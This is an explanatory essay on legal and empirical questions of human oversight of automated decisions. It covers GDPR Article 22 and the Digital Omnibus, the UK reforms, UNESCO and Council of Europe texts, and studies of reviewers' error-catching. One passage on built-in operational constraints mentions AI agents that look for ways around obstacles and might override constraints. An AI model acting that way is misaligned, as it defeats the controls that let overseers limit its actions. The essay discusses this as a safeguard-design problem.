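On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 22. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the Commission presented as simplification. The new paragraph 1 would allow a decision with legal or similarly significant effects to be based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. A new clause in the contract exception would allow an automated decision to count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

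The accompanying recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), explains that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also have made it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one. The bank would thus have to compare its software only with other software, and the woman whose loan it refused could no longer argue that someone could have read her application.

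The Commission had a reasonable point about legal certainty. In principle, a human can almost always decide on a loan, so under a very strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. WP251 itself accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need to shortlist automatically. But that example depends on volume, and the Commission's clause has no volume condition, so a lender with ten applications a week could also rely on it.

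European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, objected to both changes. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that the rewrite turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, while human intervention could become a formality.

The objection to the new necessity clause is the stronger of the two, because the clause would allow decisions that a company may not be able to justify today. Logically, "may only where" allows exactly the same decisions as "may not, except where", and the new wording would also remove the old doubt about whether a person has to object first. But courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

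Another part of the package would have affected the explanation that CK won in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because people get it by requesting access to their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse or charge for requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A bank might then have refused or charged an applicant who wanted the explanation in order to sue. In the February 2026 compromise, the Council of the EU limited this ground for refusing or charging to requests where the company can demonstrate an abusive intention.

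### Where the file stands

That compromise, dated 20 February 2026, also dropped the rewrite of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the change to the article's structure among the deletions it welcomes. The rewrite apparently stayed out in the following months. On 11 June the Council's presidency listed seventeen measures to simplify the GDPR and cookie rules in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), and none concerned Article 22. The presidency argued that simplification should not lead to substantive revisions of the GDPR's core principles.

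Some critics wanted the Council to go further. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council was trimming the legal text, adding to the recitals and leaving more interpretive power with regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Dropping the rewrite of Article 22 does leave the meaning of "necessary" to data protection authorities and courts. Whether that is a defect depends largely on whether one thinks they have read the word too strictly.

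The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Article 22 is not among the main GDPR changes that White describes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and privacy in electronic communications, according to *Ranking*, an analysis by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. Parliament and the member states will then negotiate a final text. The present Article 22 remains the law until they adopt one, and the Commission's wording could still return in the negotiations.

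This file is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital legislation. That amendment gives a bank more time to bring its credit-scoring system into line with the AI Act, but it does not delay the bank's obligations under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The United Kingdom's version

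The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under these, companies may generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The tighter restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

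A British bank can therefore refuse the €8,000 loan automatically without showing that automation was necessary or that the applicant consented. It still needs a lawful basis for using her data, but its legitimate interest in assessing risk may be enough. EDRi's term, a permission with conditions, fits the British law better than it fits the Commission's proposal, which would have kept the closed list of three exceptions.

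The British law is more explicit about the human's role. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so they could require more of reviewers or accept a brief check as sufficient.

### How good the human must be

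In both legal systems, the safeguards apply only when software makes the decision alone. If the bank's software refuses the loan alone, the woman can demand human intervention and contest the result. If an employee with real authority reads her file and refuses the loan, Article 22 gives her neither right, even if the employee misread her payslips. She keeps her other GDPR rights, such as having inaccurate data corrected, but they do not oblige the bank to reconsider its judgement.

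A bank can therefore reduce its duties under Article 22 by adding an employee to the process. That may help applicants if the employee catches mistakes, but the article does not require evidence that this happens. WP251 partly fills this gap by requiring the employee to have authority and competence and to consider the relevant data. However, it sets no minimum time per case and no error rate, and companies need not show that employee involvement improves decisions.

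Even a competent employee cannot check a credit score of 580 if the agency keeps its weights secret. *SCHUFA* helps to some extent, since the score still counts as an automated decision if the employee draws strongly on it. But that test depends on how much the employee relies on the score, not on how good the result is. If an employee distrusts an accurate score, follows their own hunches and turns away more people who would have repaid, Article 22 is less likely to apply.

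## Oversight in United Nations and Council of Europe texts

Human rights law gives a person the right to a fair hearing or an effective remedy whether an official, a program or both made the decision. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a bank customer can lose the right to contest a refused loan because an employee read her file before the decision.

States have the primary duty to secure these rights. The Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) describes this as an obligation of result, meaning that states may choose their means, provided that the outcome conforms to their human rights obligations. If a benefits agency using AI wrongly refused disability claims and the claimants had nowhere to complain, the government could not defend itself by showing that case handlers were able to override the system. Because the rules exist for the claimant,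 oversight also includes courts, auditors and complaint bodies, as well as the question of whether the agency should use such a system at all.

### Responsibility in the UNESCO Recommendation

The *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has the widest reach of the UN and Council of Europe texts. UNESCO's General Conference adopted it in November 2021 and recommended that member states apply it "on a voluntary basis".

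Its paragraph on human oversight, number 35, begins by calling on states to ensure that people can trace ethical and legal responsibility to physical persons or "existing legal entities", both at every stage of an AI system's life and when someone seeks a remedy. The word "existing" seems to rule out making the AI system itself a legal person that takes the blame. A claimant whom the benefits system wrongly refuses must be able to hold the agency, the software firm or an official to account.

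UNESCO concludes that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. It does not define the phrase, but in paragraph 43 it calls for impact assessments, audits and protection for whistle-blowers. For the benefits system, a national audit office might compare refusal rates across types of disability and discuss the results with disability organisations. This could reveal a pattern that case handlers would miss because each sees only their own files.

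Paragraph 36 accepts that people will sometimes hand decisions to AI systems because the systems work well. Humans still decide whether to cede control "in limited contexts", and an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability". An agency that gives up control over individual decisions therefore remains responsible for them.

This works reasonably well when errors come to light later. A minister who is accountable for wrongful refusals has a reason to pay for audits and withdraw a bad system. But a person can be responsible for a decision without being able to judge it. If the system predicts recovery from signs that no doctor can see, the public won't know whether the refusals were wrong, even though it will know whom to blame for them.

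UNESCO is stricter about grave decisions, though its two paragraphs on them differ slightly. Under paragraph 36, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems "as a rule". Paragraph 26 omits that qualifier and calls for "final human determination" in life and death decisions and where the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse, which could include deporting someone or taking a child into care. Read literally, it would cover an implanted defibrillator that uses AI to recognise a dangerous heart rhythm and must deliver a shock within seconds. Nobody would want a doctor to approve each shock, so a sensible reading would put the human determination earlier, when the doctor and patient choose the device and its settings.

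Paragraph 26 also requires a justification for using AI. The AI method must be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and have a rigorous scientific basis. UNESCO rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

Paragraphs 37 and 38 of UNESCO's recommendation cover people affected by AI decisions. They warn that a lack of transparency can infringe the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and that it limits where AI systems can legally be used. People should know when an AI system has made or informed a decision. If the decision affects their rights, they should have access to the reasons and be able to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct it. This option applies even if the software did not decide alone, unlike the safeguards in Article 22. Its weakness is that UNESCO's member states agreed only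 to a recommendation.

### The right to a human judge

*Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) concludes that a tribunal can be independent and impartial under human rights law only if people have access to a human judge. It also concludes that people entitled to choose their own counsel must be able to choose a human lawyer. The report, A/80/169, went to the UN General Assembly in July 2025. Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert whose reports do not bind states.

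The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, considers this right absolute, so states may not make exceptions to it.
2. Judges are independent only if they decide without improper influence, direct or indirect, "from any quarter". They are impartial only if they are free of personal bias and also appear so to a reasonable observer.
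3. Governments and companies that design, train or supply an AI system can influence its results. The court may be unable to find out how, because the system is opaque or the supplier claims trade secrecy.
4. The parties need a reasoned decision. Judges whom Satterthwaite consulted objected that AI cannot reason, that family cases call for human understanding, and that only a human finding of guilt respects a defendant's dignity.
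5. A ruling by an AI system therefore does not fulfil the right in Article 14, and the state must provide a human judge.

Satterthwaite states the conclusion in one sentence, directly after summarising the Covenant, but gives most of the reasons much later, so readers have to connect them. Some of the reasons are also stronger than others. Outside influence is a good reason to give judges control over the tools they use, but it doesn't show that a judge must be human, since governments put pressure on human judges too. The claim that AI cannot reason depends on the state of the technology. It is already hard to defend for systems that can set out a long argument for others to check, and a right based on it would weaken as models improve.

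The arguments from dignity and legitimacy are more durable because they would still apply if machines became more accurate. Satterthwaite quotes a 2025 judgment of Pakistan's Supreme Court, which traced the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". Anyone who relies on this reasoning must accept, however, that a defendant may be entitled to a human judge even when a machine would be more accurate.

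Satterthwaite does not think it is enough for a judge to sign the ruling, and considers it extremely difficult to separate tools that assist judges from tools that interfere in their decisions. An AI-generated summary of the evidence, for example, may give too little weight to a fact that would have changed the judge's mind. The judge could guard against this by reviewing all the evidence, but then the tool would save no time. Satterthwaite also cites separate UNESCO guidance for courts on the risk that judges may start justifying why they departed from the system's suggestion instead of explaining why they reached their decision.

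A human judge also offers limited protection if software has shaped the case before it reaches the courtroom. In Poland, a computer system allocates cases to judges. A Warsaw court has asked the EU's Court of Justice to rule on the system, after the authorities failed to publish its source code. In one draw, it gave one judge 56 cases and other judges few or none.

Satterthwaite accepts that courts may use AI to sort, transcribe and translate if judges decide which tools the courts adopt. Fair trial rights include a hearing without unreasonable delay, and a ruling from a human judge helps the parties little if it comes ten years late. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and its Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR that takes a couple of seconds to do an admissibility check that takes a person 44 minutes on average. In practice, individual judges have often adopted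 AI tools on their own. In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44 per cent of people working in justice systems had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent reported that their organisation had issued guidelines.

The right to a human judge extends to small claims, because a sum that looks trivial to a court may matter a great deal to the person claiming it. The principle will probably come under most pressure in these cases. Some states already use or are considering automated decisions, supervised by a human judge, for high-volume cases such as air passenger complaints. Satterthwaite lists this among the promising uses but doesn't specify how closely the judge must supervise. A judge could approve a thousand such rulings in an afternoon and still comply with the wording of the right, though this would serve few of the reasons for having it.

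### Refusing a use altogether

Governments can also decide that no amount of oversight would make a particular use acceptable. As Satterthwaite notes, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, in report A/HRC/48/31, recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot comply fully with human rights law. The High Commissioner also recommended a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist.

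A moratorium shifts the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product and starts selling it, and a regulator may look at it later, whereas a moratorium makes the provider wait until safeguards are in place. The overseer also needs to know less under a moratorium. A government can refuse to use a benefits system because nobody can tell whether it was right about a particular claimant. However, claimants also lose whatever the system did well, such as deciding straightforward claims within a day.

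Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe treaty contains a much weaker version of this idea. Each state that joins must assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for any use of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides which uses are incompatible, and it would comply if it carried out the assessment in good faith and banned nothing. The Explanatory Report reserves bans and moratoriums for unacceptable risks and recommends reviewing them regularly, so that a state can lift them when better safeguards become available.

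UNESCO's rule on life and death decisions applies most obviously to weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026 prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight. Diplomats and scholars have mostly discussed the problem as one of "meaningful human control". Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, reports that they have not agreed on what this standard requires in law or in practice, though nobody disputes that a merely symbolic human presence is not enough. The Framework Convention does not settle the question, because Article 3 excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

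### What the Framework Convention offers the person affected

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement. The drafters wanted states to apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, and did not intend to create new rights. States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on behalf of those authorities. For other companies, each state can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act.

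If the disability claimant lives in a country where the Convention is in force, Article 7 requires the state to respect her dignity and individual autonomy. The Explanatory Report interprets this to mean, among other things, that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" and that they should have control over how AI affects their lives. This alone is too general to determine how the agency should handle her file.

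Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". This oversight is mostly institutional. The Explanatory Report lists audits, certification, data protection authorities, equality bodies and human rights institutions. It encourages states to include human oversight of the systems themselves, but does not require it. An agency that uses AI to decide claims could plausibly satisfy Article 8 with an annual audit and an active regulator, even if no one looked at a claimant's case before the agency refused it.

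She gets more from Article 14, on remedies. The state must ensure that the agency documents relevant information about the system and, where appropriate, gives it to her. The information must be enough for her to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. According to the Explanatory Report, an effective remedy must be capable of putting the situation right, so an apology would not be enough if the agency still owed her the money.

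States must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them. The duty to provide information applies only to systems that could "significantly affect human rights". Each state decides what that phrase means and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. One government might include every case in which the decision-maker saw the system's score, while another might include only those in which the decision-maker had little other information.

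Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" wherever an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights, but does not specify which guarantees. Under its second paragraph, states should seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website.

Article 16 addresses risks before they reach the claimant. It requires states to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce risks to human rights throughout a system's life. These include monitoring and documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use and listening to the people whose rights are at stake. If the agency had consulted people with fluctuating conditions before it introduced the system, it might have learned that a single medical assessment describes their conditions poorly, which it could not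 have learned from an override button.

### How the right to human review disappeared

Nothing in these articles gives the claimant a right to have a person reconsider the refusal. Early drafts did. Amoroso traces the change through the documents of the two committees that prepared the treaty:

| Date | Document | Provision on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Feasibility study | Names sufficient human control and oversight as a principle that existing law does not explicitly assure |
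| December 2021 | Paper on possible elements of a treaty | For the public sector, at least a right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs |
| June 2022 | Zero Draft | A right to human review and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human |
| January 2023 | Revised Zero Draft | Similar provisions |
| July 2023 | Consolidated Working Draft | No right to human review, but the option of dealing with a human remains |
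| December 2023 | Draft after the second reading | No such option, only a bracketed reference to the importance of human review or oversight |
| May 2024 | Adopted text | No reference to human review or human oversight |

The right in the Zero Draft covered decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, if they could affect a person's human rights or their legal rights and interests. It would probably have covered the refused loan.

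The official record does not explain the deletions, because the drafting group met behind closed doors. Drawing on press reports and commentary, Amoroso writes that non-member states pushed for softer language and that the United States in particular opposed binding rules on human involvement. Critics believed the drafters had weakened the text to attract more signatories and make it the first global treaty on AI. Two of the Council of Europe's own institutions objected near the end of the drafting. Its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard in March 2024, and its Parliamentary Assembly voted unanimously in April in favour of restoring human review to Article 15.

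The remaining reference to human oversight is in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report. Where an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, procedural guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", with human review before or after the decision. Overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

Paragraph 103 also calls, where appropriate, for built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and for a system that responds to its human operator. Recital 73 of the AI Act contains the same idea. Such a constraint works even when the person overseeing the system is inattentive. If the eligibility software has no access to the payment system, it cannot stop anyone's benefit, however confident its assessment. An engineer can check this fairly easily for a simple scoring program. It is harder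 to establish that an AI agent that writes code and looks for ways around obstacles cannot override a constraint, and paragraph 103 gives no method for testing this.

Amoroso classes the explanatory report as a supplementary aid, which courts can use when a treaty's text is unclear, because its drafters stated at the outset that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Without that statement, the report could have formed part of the treaty's context under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties. It seems to meet the conditions that government experts wrote it and no state objected. Article 15 is unclear enough for courts to use the report, but the words "should" and "for instance" in the paragraph describe a preferred method, not a duty. It would also be odd to find a duty in the commentary after the negotiators had removed it from the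 treaty itself.

### Whether human rights law requires oversight anyway

Amoroso nevertheless thinks general human rights law requires states to provide human oversight. The European Court of Human Rights has consistently held that states have positive obligations, or duties to act, which include regulating activities that foreseeably endanger people's rights. The cases have traditionally concerned dangers such as hazardous industry and pollution, and Amoroso applies the same reasoning to AI systems that make or inform decisions about people.

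AI systems misread context, invent facts and can go badly wrong after tiny changes to their input. People make different mistakes. Amoroso attributes the difference to a "semantic gap", meaning that AI systems detect statistical patterns without understanding what the patterns are about. A person can therefore often catch a failure that the system could not recognise. For example, a case handler would see that a claimant "living at" a hospital address is an inpatient, while a program might record a change of residence and stop the payments.

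So far, the argument shows only that human oversight is one useful safeguard. States normally choose how to meet an obligation of result, so a government could reply that it prefers better testing or a second AI system that checks the first. Amoroso answers that automated processes cannot replicate the distinctive features of human judgement and are unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. A state that must contain the risk has to use human oversight if technical safeguards cannot replace it.

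Nearly all of the argument depends on that last premise, which is empirical. For it to hold, humans must make the decisions better, though they need not be perfect. Suppose the benefits system gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong. A handler who corrects 20 of those errors but wrongly changes 30 sound decisions leaves the agency with 60 errors. Amoroso justifies oversight by the violations it prevents, so by that reasoning the state would have a reason to remove the handler or change the handler's role.

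Two AI systems built on different data and methods may also fail in different ways, and one may catch the other's mistakes, so the difference between human and machine errors is not a reason to require a human in particular. Researchers can measure how often two such systems make the same mistakes. Amoroso prudently limits the claim to the present, but this means the duty could lapse for one task after another as AI systems improve.

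Amoroso acknowledges that a badly placed overseer achieves little. Overseers need power over the system while it operates, training in how it fails, an interface that gives them reasons without nudging them towards acceptance, and an employer that doesn't punish them for intervening. Time pressure and deference to superiors can turn review into rubber-stamping. These conditions make the argument more convincing but also narrow its conclusion. A state must protect people against the foreseeable errors of AI systems, and where no other safeguard works, it must arrange for effective human oversight. This duty is substantial, but it does not amount to a permanent right to have a human involved in every decision.

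A right to an effective remedy gives the claimant a stronger argument, because she has to show that the decision in her case may have violated her rights and that she has no effective way to challenge it. She does not have to prove that human reviewers are more accurate than the benefits system on average.

### Which texts bind states

Convention 108+ comes closer than the Framework Convention to an individual right against automated decisions. This 2018 revision of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention is open to states outside Europe. Article 9 gives each person the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". It also lets them ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results are applied to them. A law can authorise exceptions to the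 first right if it includes suitable safeguards.

The right in Article 9 is mainly a right to be heard. The bank's customer could explain that the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else, and the bank would have to take that into account. But the article does not mention a human, so it leaves open whether a program that read her explanation and recalculated the score would be enough. The revised convention's explanatory report carries more weight than the AI convention's, since the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it. But the revision needs 38 ratifying states to take effect and still had fewer in 2025. The original convention, which lacks this right, remains in force.

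The Framework Convention on AI would also bind the states that ratify it, but it is not in force either. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's record of the treaty listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The EU counts towards the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state of the Council. No EU member state appears on the list, so the three will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

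The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories had ratified it on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Some websites have reported an earlier date. In an update dated August 2025, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that the treaty would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The United Kingdom and Norway had only signed it, and France is not listed as having signed or ratified it.

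For now, claimants who want to rely on a binding human rights treaty have to use older ones, chiefly the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and, in Europe, the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither mentions AI, but both guarantee a fair hearing and an effective remedy. Courts will have to decide case by case how much human involvement those rights require.

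## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

Amoroso's case for a duty of human oversight depends on people catching failures that an AI system cannot detect. Article 14 of the AI Act is based on much the same expectation. Researchers have been testing that expectation for decades, first on pilots and control-room staff and more recently on people who work with AI.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, and each can fail in ordinary ways. A cashier who sees the till charge the wrong price lacks causal power if only an absent manager has the key to change it. A father checking his daughter's chemistry homework lacks epistemic access if he has forgotten how to balance an equation, however carefully he reads. A guard who dozes off in front of the monitors has lost self-control. A mechanic who earns commission on repairs may not question a faulty diagnostic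 reading, because his intentions don't fit the job of checking it.

Some working conditions have mixed effects. Sterz and colleagues note that having to justify decisions can make overseers more attentive, but having to file a report after every override may lead them to let a wrong output stand. They also describe a manager who has to both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the ranking. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

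### The assumption behind 41 policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by algorithm, fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Green argued that all of them assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence was against this. Judges and child welfare staff do overrule algorithms, but overruling a correct recommendation makes the decision worse.

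Green wanted agencies to show that people can oversee a particular algorithm before relying on that oversight. Four years later, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, described human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, used their title to describe organisations that advertise a human in the loop without showing what the human achieves.

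Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite studies in which operators did find the errors of automated systems.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of evidence, with 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

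On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which statisticians would usually call small. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. A hospital that must keep its doctors would therefore have reason to give them AI, but this result doesn't show that the doctors improve on the AI.

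What matters most for oversight is whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

One study in the collection shows both effects with AI systems of equal accuracy. The AI identified fake hotel reviews correctly 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

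In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, the arrangement many oversight rules are written for. However, the results varied widely, many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals, and the AI systems are several generations old. If the pattern still holds, then as AI improves, giving a human the final decision will lower accuracy on a growing number of tasks. Wilson and colleagues also infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

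### Overseers and a discriminatory recommendation

Oversight of hiring and lending tools is supposed to prevent discrimination as well as mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether it does in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

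The researchers had 528 members of the public do timed arithmetic and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would perform. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and a "fair" model left them out. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's.

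The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as often as the others followed the fair model. Professionals without AI had tended to favour women and Germans. Those using the fair model showed no preference for women, while those using the generic model favoured men and also disadvantaged Italians.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The grades influenced each choice only weakly, but over thousands of choices this changed which groups did well.

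The payment scheme may explain part of the result. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums, and the generic hiring model had predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91 per cent against 85). Recruiters lost no money for discriminating. But many employers set similar incentives, and in follow-up sessions with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Warning people about bias improves their epistemic access but doesn't change their intentions.

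### When review improves accuracy

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer fixes a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct outputs. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

errors after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review improves accuracy only if this total is smaller than *e*. That requires (1 − *e*)*f* < *ed*, or

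*f* < *ed* / (1 − *e*)

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil. An agency could test this without knowing how many errors its system makes, by asking an independent panel to re-examine a sample of the decisions the reviewer changed. If the changes introduced more errors than they fixed, the review is lowering accuracy.

The limit on *f* becomes very strict as the system improves:

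| System's error rate (*e*) | Limit on *f* if the reviewer fixes half the errors | Limit on *f* if the reviewer fixes all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, even a reviewer who catches every error must leave at least 999 of every 1,000 correct outputs alone.

Suppose a benefits handler catches half of an automated system's errors and wrongly changes 1 in 100 of its correct decisions. If the system decides 100,000 claims and gets 2 per cent wrong, the handler removes 1,000 errors and adds 980, a small improvement. If a new version cuts the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the same handler removes 50 errors and adds 999, leaving more than ten times as many wrong decisions as the system would have made alone.

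A real handler would probably change fewer decisions as they came to trust the system, so *f* would fall, but *d* would probably fall too. Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to turn to other things when checking rarely finds anything. A handler who changes nothing does no damage, but the agency is paying for a review that has no effect.

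In the same notation, the override rate, or the share of decisions that a reviewer changes, is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. It is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors because it counts good and bad changes together. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, and two handlers each review all the claims and change 50 decisions, an override rate of 5 per cent. The first handler changes only wrong decisions, which leaves 50 errors. The second corrects 5 errors and makes 45 correct decisions wrong, which leaves 140.

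A very low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the group, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation. If the computer put one person in ten in the wrong group, the clerks corrected fewer than a tenth of those errors. But the computer may have been nearly always right, leaving them little to correct, and we can't tell which was the case from the override rate alone.

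### Measurements with newer models

Few experiments measure both *d* and *f*. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) come close in *EduPanel*, whose system uses Google's gemini-3-flash model to score teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, rated 12 videos on ten criteria, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable planted errors.

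The experts doubted 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the sound scores. If they had overturned every score they doubted, they would have improved accuracy only where the AI was wrong in more than about 18 per cent of cases. With an AI that was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, they would have raised the error rate to about 12 per cent.

The experts seldom revised their scores, so these figures reflect how well they suspected errors more than how well they corrected them. The AI's unaltered commentary also helped them, cutting their average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the test was easier than real oversight in some respects, because Dong and colleagues told the experts to verify the scores and not copy them, and kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video.

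Doctors did no better with written text. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and missed omissions about as often as outright mistakes.

Training in how AI works may not protect people from bad advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. That group's diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for physicians whose suggestions contained no errors, according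 to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the physicians who received it. The trial still shows that physicians with AI training, who were free to ignore the suggestions, did not filter out the bad ones.

People can also fail to benefit from a system that is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so little of its advantage carried over to the physicians who had access to it. The physicians were using the model as an aid rather than checking a finished diagnosis, so the trial does not directly measure *f*.

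### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. If a missed error does *c* times as much harm as a wrong reversal, review is worthwhile if *f* is below *c* × *ed* / (1 − *e*). Suppose a system that reads scans misses a tumour in 0.1 per cent of cases, and a missed tumour is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up appointment. A doctor who catches half of the missed tumours can call back up to about 5 per cent of healthy patients before the review does more harm than good. Without the weighting, the limit is 0.05 per cent.

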